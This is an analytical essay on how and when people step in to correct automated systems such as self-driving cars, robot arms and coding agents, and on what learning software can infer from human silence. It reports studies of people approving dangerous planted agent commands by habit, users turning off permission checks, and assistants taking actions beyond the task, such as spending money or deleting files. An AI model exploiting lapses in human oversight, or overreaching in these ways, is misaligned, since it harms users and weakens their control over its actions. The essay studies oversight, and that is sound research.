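In October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 mph in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get round a truck. According to Waymo's official collision report (2018), the test driver took control out of caution and started to change lanes to the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The vehicles collided, and the motorcyclist reported injuries.

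Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) adds that the driver was concentrating on the car ahead, while the software was also tracking the motorcycle. In the company's simulation, the software slowed down, moved slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, and one crash is little evidence of how often takeovers do harm. It is still plausible that a driver who takes over to avoid one hazard could have less information than the software about another.

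Drivers who have not been steering need time to take in the scene. This delay is also part of L in the burden formula, but traffic, unlike a robot arm, can't pause while the person catches up. A driver who acts at once avoids the delay but takes on more risk. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, a 2025 paper on takeover decisions, notes that too little time can lead to rushed, worse choices. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after a handover because the driver's mental state is changing quickly then and the risk is higher.

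*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, finds that drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations, including those with 8 seconds or less to act, and more slowly when another task has been occupying their mind. But a fast takeover isn't necessarily safe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier research in which mental load and understanding of the situation also affected how well drivers took over.

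Much of this research uses simulators in which the car asks the driver to take control, and according to the review, times measured in real cars can differ substantially. Drivers who step in unasked are in a different position because they have usually noticed something already. The findings support the general idea that a hurried takeover is risky, but they don't provide a failure rate to use in the threshold rule for voluntary interventions.

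The chance that a correction will fail raises the threshold for stepping in, as with the office user's unreliable corrections. A driver's takeover may be most likely to fail when there is least time, which is also when leaving the machine alone may be most dangerous. The error loss and the threshold are then both high, and the driver has a second or two to judge which is higher.

### Blame for acting and for not acting

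A driver who judges the physical risk correctly may still worry about what others will think afterwards. Awad and Levine (2020) had people read about cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had one driver in control and another standing by to intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In a "bad intervention", the first driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales.

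The regression results for the first experiment, which had 786 participants, imply a blame rating of about 85 for a human on standby who wrongly steps in and about 76 for one who wrongly does nothing. In the second experiment, the figures are about 82 and 68. (These figures are calculated from the published coefficients, which average over different kinds of car. Awad and Levine did not test this comparison.) The machine's rating differs far more between the two cases. In the first experiment, it is about 19 when the machine was driving correctly until the human overrode it, and about 60 when the machine made the original mistake. The machine therefore takes a much larger share of the blame when the human fails to step in than when the human wrongly overrides it.

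People who don't step in still risk being blamed. When a human and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more in all five experiments, although the gap was less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. TU Delft's *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes a later experiment in which participants mainly blamed the driver of a partially automated car, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash.

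Blame can raise or lower the threshold. The office user interrupts if the chance q that a message has the outdated agenda attached is above 30%. Suppose colleagues would be annoyed if the user held up a correct message, and the user would give up 5 minutes to avoid their annoyance. Interrupting is then worthwhile only if 10q > 3 + 5(1 − q), which means q must be above 53%. If colleagues would be just as annoyed when the user let the wrong agenda through, the threshold is 40%. That is still above 30% because, at a 30% chance of error, most interruptions hold up a correct message. If colleagues would be annoyed only when the user let the wrong agenda through, the threshold is 20%.

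Doctors who overrule an AI risk being blamed in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

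Those radiologists had made a clear mistake. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) used a case in which the right decision was less obvious. A doctor accepted or rejected an AI's standard or unusual advice on a chemotherapy dose, and the cancer patient was harmed. The study asked 1,202 US adults to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated accepting standard advice at 5.45 and rejecting it at 4.74. For unusual advice, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, which the researchers found to be statistically equivalent.

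However, a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives an unusual dose, so part of that first gap may reflect the treatment. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose removes this problem. Doctors who gave the standard dose were rated 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if they had chosen it against the AI's advice. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Contradicting the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points with either dose. The German results were less consistent. Laypeople showed a significant gap only for the standard dose, and a smaller sample of 248 physicians only for the unusual one. The effect is modest and comes from an imagined lawsuit, but it may be enough to make a doctor who is already unsure follow the AI.

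### Which costs could be removed

Much of this blame depends on how a hospital organises the work. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors, again about a radiologist who saw no bleeding in a scan that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning, although the radiologist's conclusion was the same. The second reading takes time, so the hospital would be reducing the blame by adding to the radiologist's work.

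Telling people about the AI's mistakes can be an easier way to reduce blame. In the Brown study, some participants learned what share of the AI's negative results were wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information cut the proportion siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, says knowing about AI errors also makes people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI.

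Some of the effort can also be removed. The learning robot arm spared people the repeated pushes, and a log that opened at the faulty step would save the office user some of the 3 minutes. The user would still have to explain what should have happened, because the assistant may have no other way to get that information. Better displays can shorten the time a driver needs to understand the traffic, but the driver still has to look. This kind of effort would remain even with a good interface and a fair employer.

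A burden that could be removed is still a real loss to the person who bears it. A radiologist who accepts an AI's finding for fear of a lawsuit has a good reason, but it has no bearing on whether the finding is right. The patient gains nothing from the radiologist's legal safety and would be better off with a doctor who felt free to disagree. Software that learned from the radiologist's silence would need to account for the fear of being sued as well as the time a correction takes, but an activity log normally records only the time.

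## When people step in, in experiments and in use

Experiments with robots and records of people using AI agents suggest that people are less consistent about stepping in than the threshold rule implies, although some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The rule gives each person one cost of stepping in and one level of noise. Under it, the office user would treat a 4-minute error the same way on the first morning as after a month, and would be no stricter with a reliable assistant than with a careless one.

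### A good robot and a poor one

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a robot arm was meant to put shapes into holes of the same colour, and a person could take hold of the arm and guide it elsewhere. Each of 60 people supervised 64 trials. Without correction, the robot would succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. In the remaining trials, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour or missed the holes altogether. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if more trials succeeded. In fact, the robot followed fixed paths and everyone received the maximum payment, but what participants had been told gave them good reason to correct any errors they noticed.

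People corrected the good robot sooner than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and therefore correct it later. When the arm moved directly towards its goal, people first took hold of the good robot after 13.5 seconds on average and the poor one after 14.3. When the arm exaggerated its path to make the goal obvious, the times were 13.6 and 14.8 seconds. These gaps matter because the arm was close to its destination by then, with 14% to 16% of the path left for the good robot and less than 5% for the poor one. The researchers report no such difference for a third style of movement, which disguised the goal.

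A threshold on expected loss predicts the opposite, that people will stop the poor robot sooner. A doubtful movement by a robot that fails three times out of four is probably a mistake and worth stopping at once, whereas the same movement by the good robot will probably turn out all right. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If so, people have a higher threshold for stepping in when they expect less of the robot.

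A simpler explanation is that people may have waited to be sure each push was necessary because the poor robot made them work harder. Each person corrected it in about 47 trials, compared with 18 for the good robot. The significance tests also overstate how certain the difference is, because they treat every correction as independent even though each person made dozens.

It is harder to say which robot's failures people missed more often. According to the paper, they missed 11.3% of the poor robot's failures and 2.8% of the good one's, again the reverse of what the researchers expected. But these rates don't fit the paper's other figures. The poor robot was on course to fail in 1,440 trials and succeed in 480. At a miss rate of 11.3%, people would have missed 162 failures. They also corrected 2% of the trials that would have succeeded, leaving 470 successes uncorrected. Failures would therefore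 make up 162 / (162 + 470) = 26% of the uncorrected trials. For the good robot, with 480 failures, 1,440 successes and 9.8% of the successes corrected, the same calculation gives 13 / (13 + 1,298) = 1%. The paper reports 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one. It averages over participants instead of pooling their trials, but that can't explain the gap between 26% and 4.1%.

The correction counts suggest that the paper may have swapped its two measures. It reports 1,411 corrected trials with the poor robot and 539 with the good one, but its miss rates imply about 1,287 and 608. If the measures were swapped, people missed 4.1% of the poor robot's failures and 7.1% of the good one's, which is 59 and 34 misses. Those misses are 11.6% of the poor robot's 509 uncorrected trials and 2.5% of the good robot's 1,381. These percentages are close to the 11.3% and 2.8% that the paper prints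 as miss rates.

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures missed, as printed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that failed, as printed | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that failed, calculated from the printed miss rates | 26% | 1% |
| Share of failures missed, if the labels are exchanged | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that failed, if the labels are exchanged | 11.6% | 2.5% |

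A mix-up of labels is only an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits much better than the printed version. If the labels were mixed up, people missed more of the good robot's failures, as the researchers expected, though mainly at the start. Without the first eight trials, the miss rates are 3.1% for the poor robot and 4.0% for the good one, and the difference is no longer significant.

Learning software should put more trust in the lack of a correction when the robot is highly competent. Wang and colleagues recommend the opposite. But with or without the exchange of labels, an uncorrected trial was far more likely to be a failure if the robot was poor, mainly because the poor robot failed more often. If people had missed 5% of failures with both robots and never corrected a success, 13% of the poor robot's uncorrected trials would have been failures, compared with 1.6% of the good one's.

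The experiment also tested whether people who put more effort into a correction make a more precise one. The researchers measured effort by the force and duration of the first push, and precision by how close the arm ended up to the correct position and angle. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if more effort always goes with more precision and 0 if the two are unrelated. It was positive in all six groups, but ranged only from 0.01 to 0.18. Only two values, both for the poor robot, are clearly above zero, and even at 0.18, effort accounts for about 3% of the variation in precision. This is slight support for including effort in a model of how people correct. It isn't evidence about whether effort stops them from correcting at all, because the calculation leaves out every trial in which nobody touched the robot.

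### Stalled progress

Wang and colleagues' robot made one movement per trial, so its supervisors had only that movement to judge. A robot working on a longer task can take many slightly bad steps, none of which would justify a correction on its own. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight people who supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, in 24 training runs totaling about 200,000 recorded steps. The supervisors could take control at any time with a hand-held controller.

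To measure how well the robot was doing, the researchers trained a separate expert program on each task and used its value function, V, which gives a higher score to situations from which the task can succeed sooner. The robot's recent progress was worse before a takeover than at other times, and V had usually levelled off or fallen. Compared with what the expert would have done, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its other actions, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions.

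Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a rule. The person intervenes with probability α if

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ,

and with a lower probability β otherwise. Here k is how far back the person looks and δ is the least progress that satisfies them. The researchers tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and values of δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the combination that best predicted real takeovers. They used one setting for all participants and tasks, and took α and β from the observed rates of intervention.

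They then compared the rule with two others on recordings of real supervision. One flagged moments when the robot's current action was bad, and the other flagged random moments at the average rate of intervention.

| Rule | Share of flagged moments at which people intervened | Share of interventions that the rule flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Bad current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
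| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

These figures imply that people intervened at 17.5% of the moments when progress had stalled, nearly four times the rate of about 4.6% at other moments. The difference was much smaller for bad actions, with rates of 11.4% when the action was bad and about 6.9% otherwise. Progress is the better predictor, but more than four out of five stalled moments passed without an intervention, and neither measure predicts with much confidence when a particular person will step in. The paper describes both the recordings used to choose k and δ and those used for the comparison as held out. If they were the same recordings, the comparison is biased in favor of the progress rule.

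In a second, less direct test, the researchers used each rule to simulate a supervisor, trained robots under that supervisor with six learning methods, and ranked the methods by final success. They also had four real people supervise the same six methods. The progress rule gave exactly the same ranking as the real supervisors. Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but some methods may have been so close that a few more runs would have reordered them.

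According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. The biggest doubt about this result is what participants thought they were supposed to do. If the researchers had asked them to intervene in those cases, the result partly reflects the instructions.

The progress rule changes what counts as an error more than it changes the threshold. Suppose the office assistant keeps trying to open a damaged file, delaying the user by half a minute each time. With the usual 3-minute cost and 1-minute noise, a user who judged each attempt separately would step in 0.6% of the time. A user who added up the delays would have lost 4 minutes after eight attempts, and would step in 84% of the time. The user can't recover those 4 minutes, so they are a reason to step in only because an assistant that has failed eight times will probably fail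 a ninth.

People who took over often did no better than the robot. The human's action scored higher than the robot's on the expert program's value function in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, and 30% of takeovers left the robot further from finishing than before. People should have a higher threshold for making corrections that often fail, so these participants may have overestimated how well they could steer. Some may also have had a different method in mind, such as grasping the object from the other side, which could be valid but still score lower.

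### What experience changes

Someone who knows a machine well knows which difficulties it can get out of by itself. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a tracked robot as it explored four simulated tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of AI or robotics, and five had substantial experience. Participants could send the robot to a new point on the map if they thought it was in difficulty. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they stepped in. The robot failed at some point in each tunnel, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage.

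Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the two more experienced groups, who waited until the robot was closer to failing. One participant with intermediate experience reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall, because it sometimes solves such problems in that time. The researchers also ran the simulation forward from each intervention. The robot explored more of the tunnels after help from the more experienced groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without help.

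The experienced participants need not have been more tolerant than the novices. Suppose two users both have a threshold of 3 minutes, and the office assistant makes a mistake that would lose them 5 minutes unless it notices and undoes it. A user who thinks there is a 10% chance the assistant will undo the mistake expects to lose 4.5 minutes and steps in 93% of the time. A user who thinks the chance is 50% expects to lose 2.5 minutes and steps in 31% of the time. Such a difference in expected loss would also fit the confidence ratings that 19 of the tunnel participants gave. Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while the intermediate group gave 4.2.

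The experiment had only five experts, and the analysis treats each person's four runs as independent. Differences between tunnels also explained more of the variation in timing than expertise did. The design itself could have affected when people stepped in. Each participant had one intervention per tunnel, so anyone who expected worse trouble later had a reason to save it. Stepping in also ended the run, which gave bored participants a reason to do it early.

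Records of Claude Code seem to show the opposite. Experienced users interrupt the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But new users have less need to interrupt because, as Anthropic points out, they more often approve each action beforehand. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks.

Experienced users' turns may also contain more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions and each prompt from an expert about 12. If those figures applied to new and experienced users, the interruption rate per action would fall slightly with experience, from 1% to 0.75%. They may not apply, because the analysis rated expertise at the task in hand, and someone can use the product for months and still be a beginner at a particular task.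 Even so, more interruptions per turn needn't mean a lower threshold. The expertise ratings can't be used to tell whether experts correct Claude more, because a model assigned them partly by looking at whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user.

Many interruptions do not correct an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, which resembles the stalled progress in the robot study. Users had received enough help to carry on alone in 7%, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and had changed their minds about the requirements in 5%.

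People can also intervene less often without any change in their threshold. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The simplest explanation is that the agent made fewer mistakes for them to correct.

### Threshold, inattention or habit

Permission prompts are a severe test of the threshold rule. Refusing takes one click, the same as approving, and the main drawback is that the agent may have to find another way to do the job. A dangerous command can do far more harm than that. With any reasonable fixed threshold, nearly everyone who understood the command would refuse it, but only 13.6% of the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused.

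Inattention affects the record differently from a high threshold. If the office user looks at only 17% of the assistant's work, they correct 17% of the outdated agendas and 2.7% of the misplaced receipts. If they look at only 5%, both rates fall proportionally, to 5% and 0.8%. If they look at everything but the effort of stepping in rises from 3 minutes to 4, they still correct practically every outdated agenda, and only the rate for receipts drops, from 16% to 2.3%.

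The testers' refusals resemble the first case. Testers refused fewer of the planted commands as sessions went on, with the rate falling from 17% to 5%, even though the commands were clearly dangerous. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those with long sessions may have been quicker to approve from the start. Testers with nothing of their own at stake could also approve such a command without breaking the threshold rule.

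Repetition doesn't always lead to such a drop. Wang and colleagues' participants missed fewer corrections in the second half of their session than in the first. They had something to watch and frequent failures to catch, whereas the testers saw a long series of prompts with nothing wrong.

Some testers do seem to have considered the command before deciding. Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through auto mode, its automated check, which blocked 937 of them. The testers had refused 137 (15%) of the blocked commands and 6 (5%) of the 116 that auto mode let through. Someone who approved purely out of habit would refuse both kinds equally often. If the commands that auto mode let through also looked less dangerous, the testers were more likely to refuse the more obviously dangerous ones.

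In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the figure alone is poor evidence of that. Most prompts are for routine commands, and if 3% of them were wrong, a careful user would reject 3%. A plan is more likely to need changes because it depends on what the user wants, and changing it can prevent many later errors. Even people who read everything and had a fixed threshold for rejecting would therefore reject plans more often than prompts. The planted commands are better evidence of reflexive approval because a careful user on a real project would have refused all of them.

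According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found automatic approval in 80 of them. Another common problem, found in 31 reports, was that the prompt lacked the information people needed to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Paying more attention to the prompt would not have helped those users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, lists habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver as reasons for repeated approval, and warns against interpreting it as growing trust.

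Anthropic has an interest in these results, since it sells Claude Code and published the tester study to justify the new default. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behaviour, but he asked for more independent verification of the company's claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

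Anthropic's figures come from real projects rather than an artificial setting. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

An independent experiment found much more resistance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without a software background approve or refuse each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants refused 60% of these and 6% of the actions that the task required.

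They refused some actions much more often than others, but refused most at similar rates. Only 12% refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it announce in public that the user was travelling. Between 65% and 68% refused each of the other five actions, which included buying $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Hardly any more people refused the lounge pass than the insurance, although we would expect a larger difference if their threshold depended only on the amount of money. People may have objected to the assistant spending any money without being asked.

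Yan's participants had good reason to read the prompts, because they should have refused seven of the 18. Reading is less worthwhile when errors are rare. Each decision in the study took about 8 seconds, so 100 prompts would take about 13 minutes. If only one in 100 is wrong, reading them all saves time only if that error would lose the user more than 13 minutes. Reading them all is therefore worthwhile to prevent a deleted database but not an outdated agenda, though the user has to know in advance that such a destructive command might come up.

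What people had done before the prompt also mattered. Yan had another 35 people set standing rules for the assistant on spending, sending, deleting and private information. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask. When it did, these participants approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. The strictest participants had already forbidden such actions, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because even counting automatic blocks, the group with rules stopped only 40% of these actions, compared with 60% for the group without. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, so the groups were not fully random, but people who had just set rules may also have felt protected and looked less critically at the assistant's requests.

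## What silence tells a learning machine

People don't correct errors consistently, but software that has rough figures for how often they correct errors of each size can still calculate how their silence changes the odds of an error. Suppose the office assistant starts filing taxi receipts under "travel". Its software initially assigns a 60% chance that this is right, a 30% chance that it is a 2-minute error each time, and a 10% chance that it is a 10-minute error. The user sees the first receipt and does nothing.

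The software can update these chances as it did for the early meetings, using the usual 3-minute cost and 1-minute noise. The products in the table add up to 0.852, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column.

| | Before | Chance of silence | Product | After one silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 60% | 99.9% | 0.599 | 70.4% |
| 2-minute error | 30% | 84.1% | 0.252 | 29.6% |
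| 10-minute error | 10% | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

One silence almost rules out the large error but leaves the probability of the small one about the same. Ruling out the large error would by itself raise that probability from 30% to 33%, but the user is slightly more likely to stay silent when nothing is wrong than when there is a small error, which brings it back to just under 30%. The expected loss per receipt falls from 1.6 minutes to 0.6, and the remaining loss comes from the small error, which the user would usually tolerate.

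The software would learn more from the same silence if correcting were easier. With the button that cuts a correction to 1 minute, the user leaves only 16% of 2-minute errors uncorrected, and one silence lowers the probability of the small error to about 9%.

Silence would tell the software much less if the user often wasn't looking. If a user looks at 17% of the assistant's work, one silence lowers the chance of a 10-minute error only from 10% to 8.5%. If the user is on a train with no signal, silence doesn't change the chance at all. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) points out that many methods for learning from a teacher assume continuous supervision, which is unlikely when a robot works for long periods.

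### Ten silences about the same habit

By the end of the month, the assistant has filed ten taxi receipts under "travel" and the user hasn't objected. If the user judges each receipt afresh, every silence is a separate piece of evidence. The user would stay silent all ten times with probability 0.841¹⁰, or 18%, if the filing were a 2-minute error, and 99% if it were correct. The chance of a small error therefore falls to about 8%. Four more silences would bring it below 5%.

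But the user may not judge each receipt afresh. Someone who glanced at the first receipt and took its error for a 1-minute nuisance may assume the same of the other nine. The chance that a 2-minute error goes uncorrected all ten times is then 84%, the same as for a single receipt, and the small error stays at about 30% however many receipts follow. The next table also includes an intermediate case, in which half of the variance in the user's judgement is fresh each time and half never changes.

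| After ten silences | No error | 2-minute error |
|---|---|---|
| All of the noise is fresh each time | 92% | 8% |
| Half of it is fresh | 81% | 19% |
| None of it is fresh | 70% | 30% |

Whether a long silence can be read as approval depends on this assumption about independence. If the noise is fresh each time, a user who corrects an error even occasionally will eventually correct it, so a long enough silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong. If the user's judgement is settled, an error that goes uncorrected the first time is one the user has decided to tolerate, and further silence adds no evidence. In the half-and-half case, it takes about 100 silences to bring the small error down to 8%.

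The overall correction rate can't show which case applies, because it is 16% for 2-minute errors in all of them. With fresh noise, 82% of users would correct at least one of ten such errors. With settled judgement, 16% would correct the error the first time and the other 84% never would. Distinguishing the cases requires records of the same person facing the same error repeatedly.

Perception researchers can separate the two kinds of noise by repeating a test. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, observers judged 25 images and then judged the same 25 again in a different order. The share of answers that matched and the share that were correct are together enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from the image and how much is new each time.

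No comparable experiment on supervising machines seems to exist, but people's judgements in other areas are fairly stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated some pairs and shuffled the layout to make them harder to recognise. The 82 participants in the larger of the two studies gave their own more common answer about 99% of the time for easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for controversial ones.

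One controversial pair split the answers 53 to 47. If every participant had decided afresh each time with those odds, their more common answer would have made up about 59% of their answers. The actual figure was 86%, so most of the disagreement was between people with fairly settled views. In a threshold model with normal noise, 86% implies that roughly four-fifths of the variance is stable. If the office user's judgement were equally stable, ten silences would leave the small error at about 24%.

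Forensic experts are also fairly consistent. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 65 examiners saw some of the same evidence twice, knowingly or not.

The examiners made a median of 70 other comparisons between the two occasions. They repeated 68% of their conclusions exactly and came within one category of the first answer 92% of the time. Only 1% of the paired answers were opposites.

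Neither study involved correcting a machine, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable when they found the decision harder. Whether to spend 3 minutes correcting a 2-minute error is a fairly close decision, so some of the noise is probably new each time. But the office user can remember leaving the last receipt uncorrected, which should make the next decision more like it. Treating the decisions as fully independent therefore looks too optimistic as a default.

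### Silent moments before a correction

Independence is even less plausible for consecutive moments of one task. A robot that records its state ten times a second collects 600 records in a minute of silence, but its supervisor has not made 600 judgements. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond to a lack of progress over a stretch of time, so silence at one step is weak evidence about that step.

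Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tried to learn more from the silence before a correction. They used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm, and assumed that the person saw each moment before a correction as slightly worse than the previous one. They trained a value function on these comparisons and used it to predict how soon the correction would come.

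In the runs Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose settings, the best configuration, in which the robot's performance steadily declined, was off by an average of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for a version in which performance first improved and then declined. In the final comparison, the steadily declining version also had a lower average error than an adaptation of Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, which labels every moment before the correction simply as "no intervention". Shuffling the order of the values worsened the predictions of five of their six models.

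These results suggest that people can already be losing patience while they are silent. But every recording in the analysis ended in a correction, so the method has no data on errors that people never correct. The office user's taxi receipts would not appear in such a data set.

### Silence as a teaching strategy

If people can praise a machine as well as correct it, silence may even be a sign of error, as it was for many of the trainers Loftin and colleagues observed. The kind of feedback a person chooses, which Jeon and colleagues call a "meta-choice", is also informative. When someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it or explaining what is wrong, that choice is evidence about how serious the problem is.

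Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, describe each trainer by two probabilities. The trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that they consider right, and with probability μ₋ after one that they consider wrong. The trainer also misjudges an action with probability ε. This gives

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

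P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose a trainer mostly rewards right actions and ignores wrong ones, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the learner starts by giving each of four possible actions a 25% chance of being right, one silence after an action lowers that action's chance to 5%. If the trainer instead mostly punishes wrong actions and ignores right ones, with the values of μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, silence raises it to 67%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, it stays at 25%.

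The researchers' first algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), makes this calculation after every action and then chooses the action most likely to be right. The designer has to supply μ₊ and μ₋ for SABL, but the second algorithm, I-SABL, infers them. Once rewards and punishments have shown the right action in some situations, I-SABL can check how often the trainer stayed silent there after right and wrong actions. It starts by treating every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ as equally likely. It then uses its current guess about the right behaviour to reweigh the combinations, uses the new weights to improve the guess, and repeats.

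In each situation, I-SABL scores an action by

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences)

and picks the action with the highest score. The weight β is positive if this trainer's silence tends to follow right actions and negative if it tends to follow wrong ones. For the trainer who mostly rewards, with the strategy known for certain, α is about 2.9 and β about −1.8, so a silence counts against an action about three-fifths as much as a punishment. Every further silence adds the same β, which means that the algorithm treats silences as independent once it has settled on a strategy.

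### Tests of SABL and I-SABL

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms with volunteers who used rewards and punishments to train an animated dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points, and the dog ran up, down, left or right.

The first study compared SABL with two algorithms that convert rewards and punishments into +1 and −1 and average them. One ignores silence and the other counts it as 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that 0 is hard to interpret because it is better than −1 but worse than +1, so it gives no clear basis for keeping an action or changing it. SABL learned the right response to all twelve positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the algorithm that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted it as 0.

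That result can't be due to a better reading of silence, because this version of SABL assumed equal values of μ₊ and μ₋ and so ignored silence too. The second study tested whether interpreting silence helps by comparing this version with I-SABL. I-SABL learned all twelve responses in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. They took about equally long to get half or three-quarters of the responses right, and I-SABL pulled ahead only later. This fits the explanation that I-SABL first needs some explicit feedback to work out what the trainer's silence means.

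However, only 26 people completed any training in the second study, and only four participants had no experience of training dogs. Loftin and colleagues report that trainers began 62 of its 83 sessions by mostly rewarding right actions and ignoring wrong ones, the strategy from which I-SABL can benefit most. Among paid online workers, who trained agents that looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, 446 of 519 sessions had frequent feedback on both right and wrong actions. When trainers give feedback this often, silence is rare and a machine can learn less from it.

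Loftin and colleagues also used simulated trainers to test what happens when the learner has the wrong strategy. The learner had to work out which of 192 behaviours the trainer wanted in a grid world. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| What the learner assumes | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes | Trainer does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; infers the strategy (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 | 44 |
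| Trainer does both | 153 | 191 | 47 |
| Trainer mostly rewards | 65 | failed in most runs | 67 |
| Trainer mostly punishes | failed in most runs | 51 | 66 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the time needed to learn from the first two trainers, but taking it to mean the opposite of what the trainer intended usually prevented learning altogether. A designer who doesn't know what silence means, and can't infer it, is therefore safer ignoring it.

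The office user, who can correct but not praise, is most like the trainer who mostly punishes. I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses from that trainer, but this figure is too optimistic for the office because the simulated trainer let 14% of wrong actions pass in silence, while the office user lets 84% of 2-minute errors pass. Nearly eleven independent silences from the office user would provide as much evidence as one from the simulated trainer.

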